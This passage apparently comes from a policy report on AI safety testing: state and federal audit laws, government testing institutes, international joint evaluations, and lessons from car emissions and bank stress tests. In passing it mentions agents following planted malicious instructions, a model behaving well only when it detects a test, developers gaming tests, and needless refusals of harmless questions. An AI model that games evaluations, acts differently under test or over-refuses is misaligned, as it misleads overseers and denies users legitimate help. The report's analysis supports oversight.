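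California's law is weaker. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which the governor approved on September 9, 2026. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Applicants for designation propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two verifiers could measure the same risk differently. The law also states that no developer has to hire a verifier. Its main incentive to hire one is that an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system.

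Earlier versions of SB 813 would have created more demand. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one version would have had courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the person suing proved otherwise. A later version, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have had a state commission on AI standards and safety develop standards for assessing models. The final law leaves out the commission and instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could agree on a common test but are not required to.

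President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The accord leaves room for later federal legislation (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves".

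Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the government and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals in early December. The companies must hire external auditors by December 31, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for controls and board reviews are due in January 2027. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The January standards matter more for shared testing, because six separate audits would be much easier to compare if they all used the same list of controls.

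| Measure | Who has to act | Demand for shared tests | Demand for bespoke audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most powerful models, though signing the Code is voluntary | Some, through standardised protocols | Yes, through external evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Little | Yes, every year from 2028 |
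| California SB 813 | No developer has to hire a verifier | Possible, through working groups | Some, from developers worried about lawsuits |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Possible, depending on the January standards | Yes, by the end of 2026 |

Two other American measures would do more for common standards. Kalkar and colleagues describe a Connecticut pilot in which up to five approved verifiers will assess AI systems against standards set by the state. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months and ask the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to develop evaluation frameworks. It would create demand for shared tests and outside assessments, but it was still a bill in October.

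### What governments have built

The UK has built the most testing capacity. Its government gave the predecessor of the AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and the institute's website listed annual funding of £66 million in 2025. That is more than three times the illustrative $25 million pooled fund, although the institute's funding also covers research other than testing. The institute has built Inspect and its own cyber ranges, and it has a team that can test models before release.

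The cyber ranges show why a regulator needs staff as well as a test. Models beat The Last Ones in April 2026 and the institute's hardest range by December. If a law had named either range as its test for dangerous models, legislators would have had to amend the law within months. The institute could replace the first range quickly because it already employed people who could build another.

The American effort has had less money. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in the 2024 budget. CAISI has still produced useful comparisons, including a September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. DeepSeek's models are open, so CAISI could run them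 without the company's permission. For closed models, CAISI depends on the developer's cooperation unless a law requires access.

The European Commission has mostly chosen to buy expertise. In 2025 it offered about €9.1 million for technical help with AI safety, in a six-part tender covering chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, wider social risks and software for testing agents. That averages about €1.5 million per part, less than the illustrative price of one shared test. The money could pay for adapting existing tests, but probably not for replacing several difficult ones every year.

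A state body can also make testing harder for small developers if it keeps its rules secret. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that only invited companies would see the government's voluntary framework for vetting models before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI companies are unhappy about this. A small developer can't prepare for requirements it hasn't seen, while a larger rival may have helped shape them. The government could avoid this problem by publishing the rules and keeping only the test items secret.

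### Testing across borders

Governments can also share tests with each other. An international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each of the ten member institutes did.

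The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the language exercise, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for people labelling the answers and the software for calculating scores. Singapore and the UK led the agent exercise, in which France, South Korea and the EU AI Office also ran models. Australia ran independent tests in both later exercises.

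Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any exercise. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the exercise on agents, but one of the leaders ran them and scored them with its own methods. National wealth can't fully explain the division, since Canada's role was similar to Kenya's. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records don't show whether either country wanted to do more.

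The division of work matters because the leaders' tools worked less well in some languages. In the exercise on agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institute took part. A regulator in Kenya or India that relied on the joint scores could get a poorer measure of the risks to its public than a regulator in Britain would. The study doesn't establish that this division caused the scoring problems, but the people best placed to notice them had little control over the tools.

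Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. As a cheaper first step, native speakers could label a sample of answers in each language, and the organisers could publish the automated scorer's error rate next to each result. A country with few testing staff could then save money by using the common test and still know where it needed to do its own testing.

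### Car emissions in Europe

European car tests show what can happen when a common test stays the same for many years. Until 2017, regulators measured new cars' carbon dioxide emissions with a laboratory test that had changed little since the 1990s. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official figures with drivers' fuel records in *From Laboratory to Road* (2018). Real emissions were about 8% above the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and 39% above it for cars sold in 2017.

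According to the European Environment Agency, average official emissions from new cars fell 30% over the same period, from about 170 grams per kilometre to 119. Adding the gaps gives real emissions of about 184 and 165 grams, a fall of only 10%, so most of the improvement on the test didn't happen on the road.

Carmakers could legally widen the gap, for example by preparing test cars in favourable ways. Volkswagen committed fraud by fitting diesel cars with software that reduced nitrogen oxide emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. American regulators said in 2015 that these emissions had reached up to 40 times the legal limit on the road. The fraud is a closer parallel to an AI model that behaves well because it detects a test, although Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception on purpose and a model could learn it in training.

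Regulators can't count on customers to report a gamed safety test, because customers may benefit from the gaming. Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee found in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021) that gaming of European emissions ratings had increased dramatically. In their simulations, car buyers usually benefited on balance because gaming kept prices down, while the extra emissions harmed the wider public. Users of a powerful AI model could likewise prefer weak safeguards because the model would refuse fewer of their requests, while other people bear most of the risk.

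Replacing the car test helped at first. The council's 2024 follow-up, using German data, found that the gap under the new test grew from about 8% in 2018 to 14% by 2022. Since 2021, new cars in the EU have also had to record their own fuel use. The closest equivalent for AI would be data on incidents and misuse after release.

The comparison with cars is limited because drivers can estimate real emissions from fuel receipts, whereas nobody can measure the risk of a rare AI catastrophe by counting past ones. A gap between AI test results and actual risk could therefore grow for longer before anyone noticed. The car figures also don't show that regulators would have done better without a common test, since real emissions did fall and outsiders could check the official figures.

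### American bank stress tests

Each year the Federal Reserve publishes a hypothetical recession scenario and estimates how much each large bank would lose in it, using its own models, which it has kept largely undisclosed. In the 2025 results, 22 banks would have lost more than $550 billion in total, and their combined capital ratio, a measure of their ability to absorb losses, would have fallen by 1.8 percentage points. The Fed uses the results to help set how much capital each bank must hold.

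When the Fed expanded its disclosures in 2019, it still declined to publish the models in full. It worried that banks would change their holdings to do well on the test without becoming safer, and that they would copy its models and all overlook the same risks. Banks objected that they had to meet requirements they couldn't predict or check, and several industry groups sued in December 2024.

In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years to make the bank's requirements steadier. In October it proposed publishing the models in detail and inviting public comment on the models, future changes to them, and the scenarios. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the October proposals, warning that they would make the test easier to game and slower to update.

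An older American test supports Barr's concern. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, published its stress-test model in full. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2015) explain in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that the regulator then did not update the model as the mortgage market changed. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. This is one case, and the outdated model could explain the failure even if neither company gamed the test. But a published rule can be harder to change, because companies have built their plans around it.

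Secrecy can also make those being tested too cautious. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), by Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, uses a theoretical model to show that a bank unsure of passing may avoid investments that would benefit society. An AI developer facing a secret refusal test might similarly make its model refuse harmless questions about medicine or computer security. A refusal test needs to include harmless requests anyway, and these would reduce the problem as long as developers know they are included.

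Averaging scores across years would be a poor rule for AI, because a new model can differ from its predecessor far more than a bank usually changes in a year. Suppose a regulator acts when a model scores 50 or higher on a test of dangerous ability. If last year's model scored 30 and this year's scores 60, the average is 45, so the regulator doesn't act even though the new model is above the threshold.

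Bank regulators also have an easier job than AI regulators. The Fed can require banks to submit the data its models need, and it can compare its estimates with records of past recessions. An AI regulator may lack the legal power to obtain a model, and it has no history of AI catastrophes to check its test against.

The dispute over public comment applies more directly. If consultation on a new cyber range took six months and models then beat the range in eight months, the range would be useful for only slightly longer than the consultation took. An AI regulator could instead consult on what the test should measure, how to score results and when to replace items, and then change the items without consulting again.
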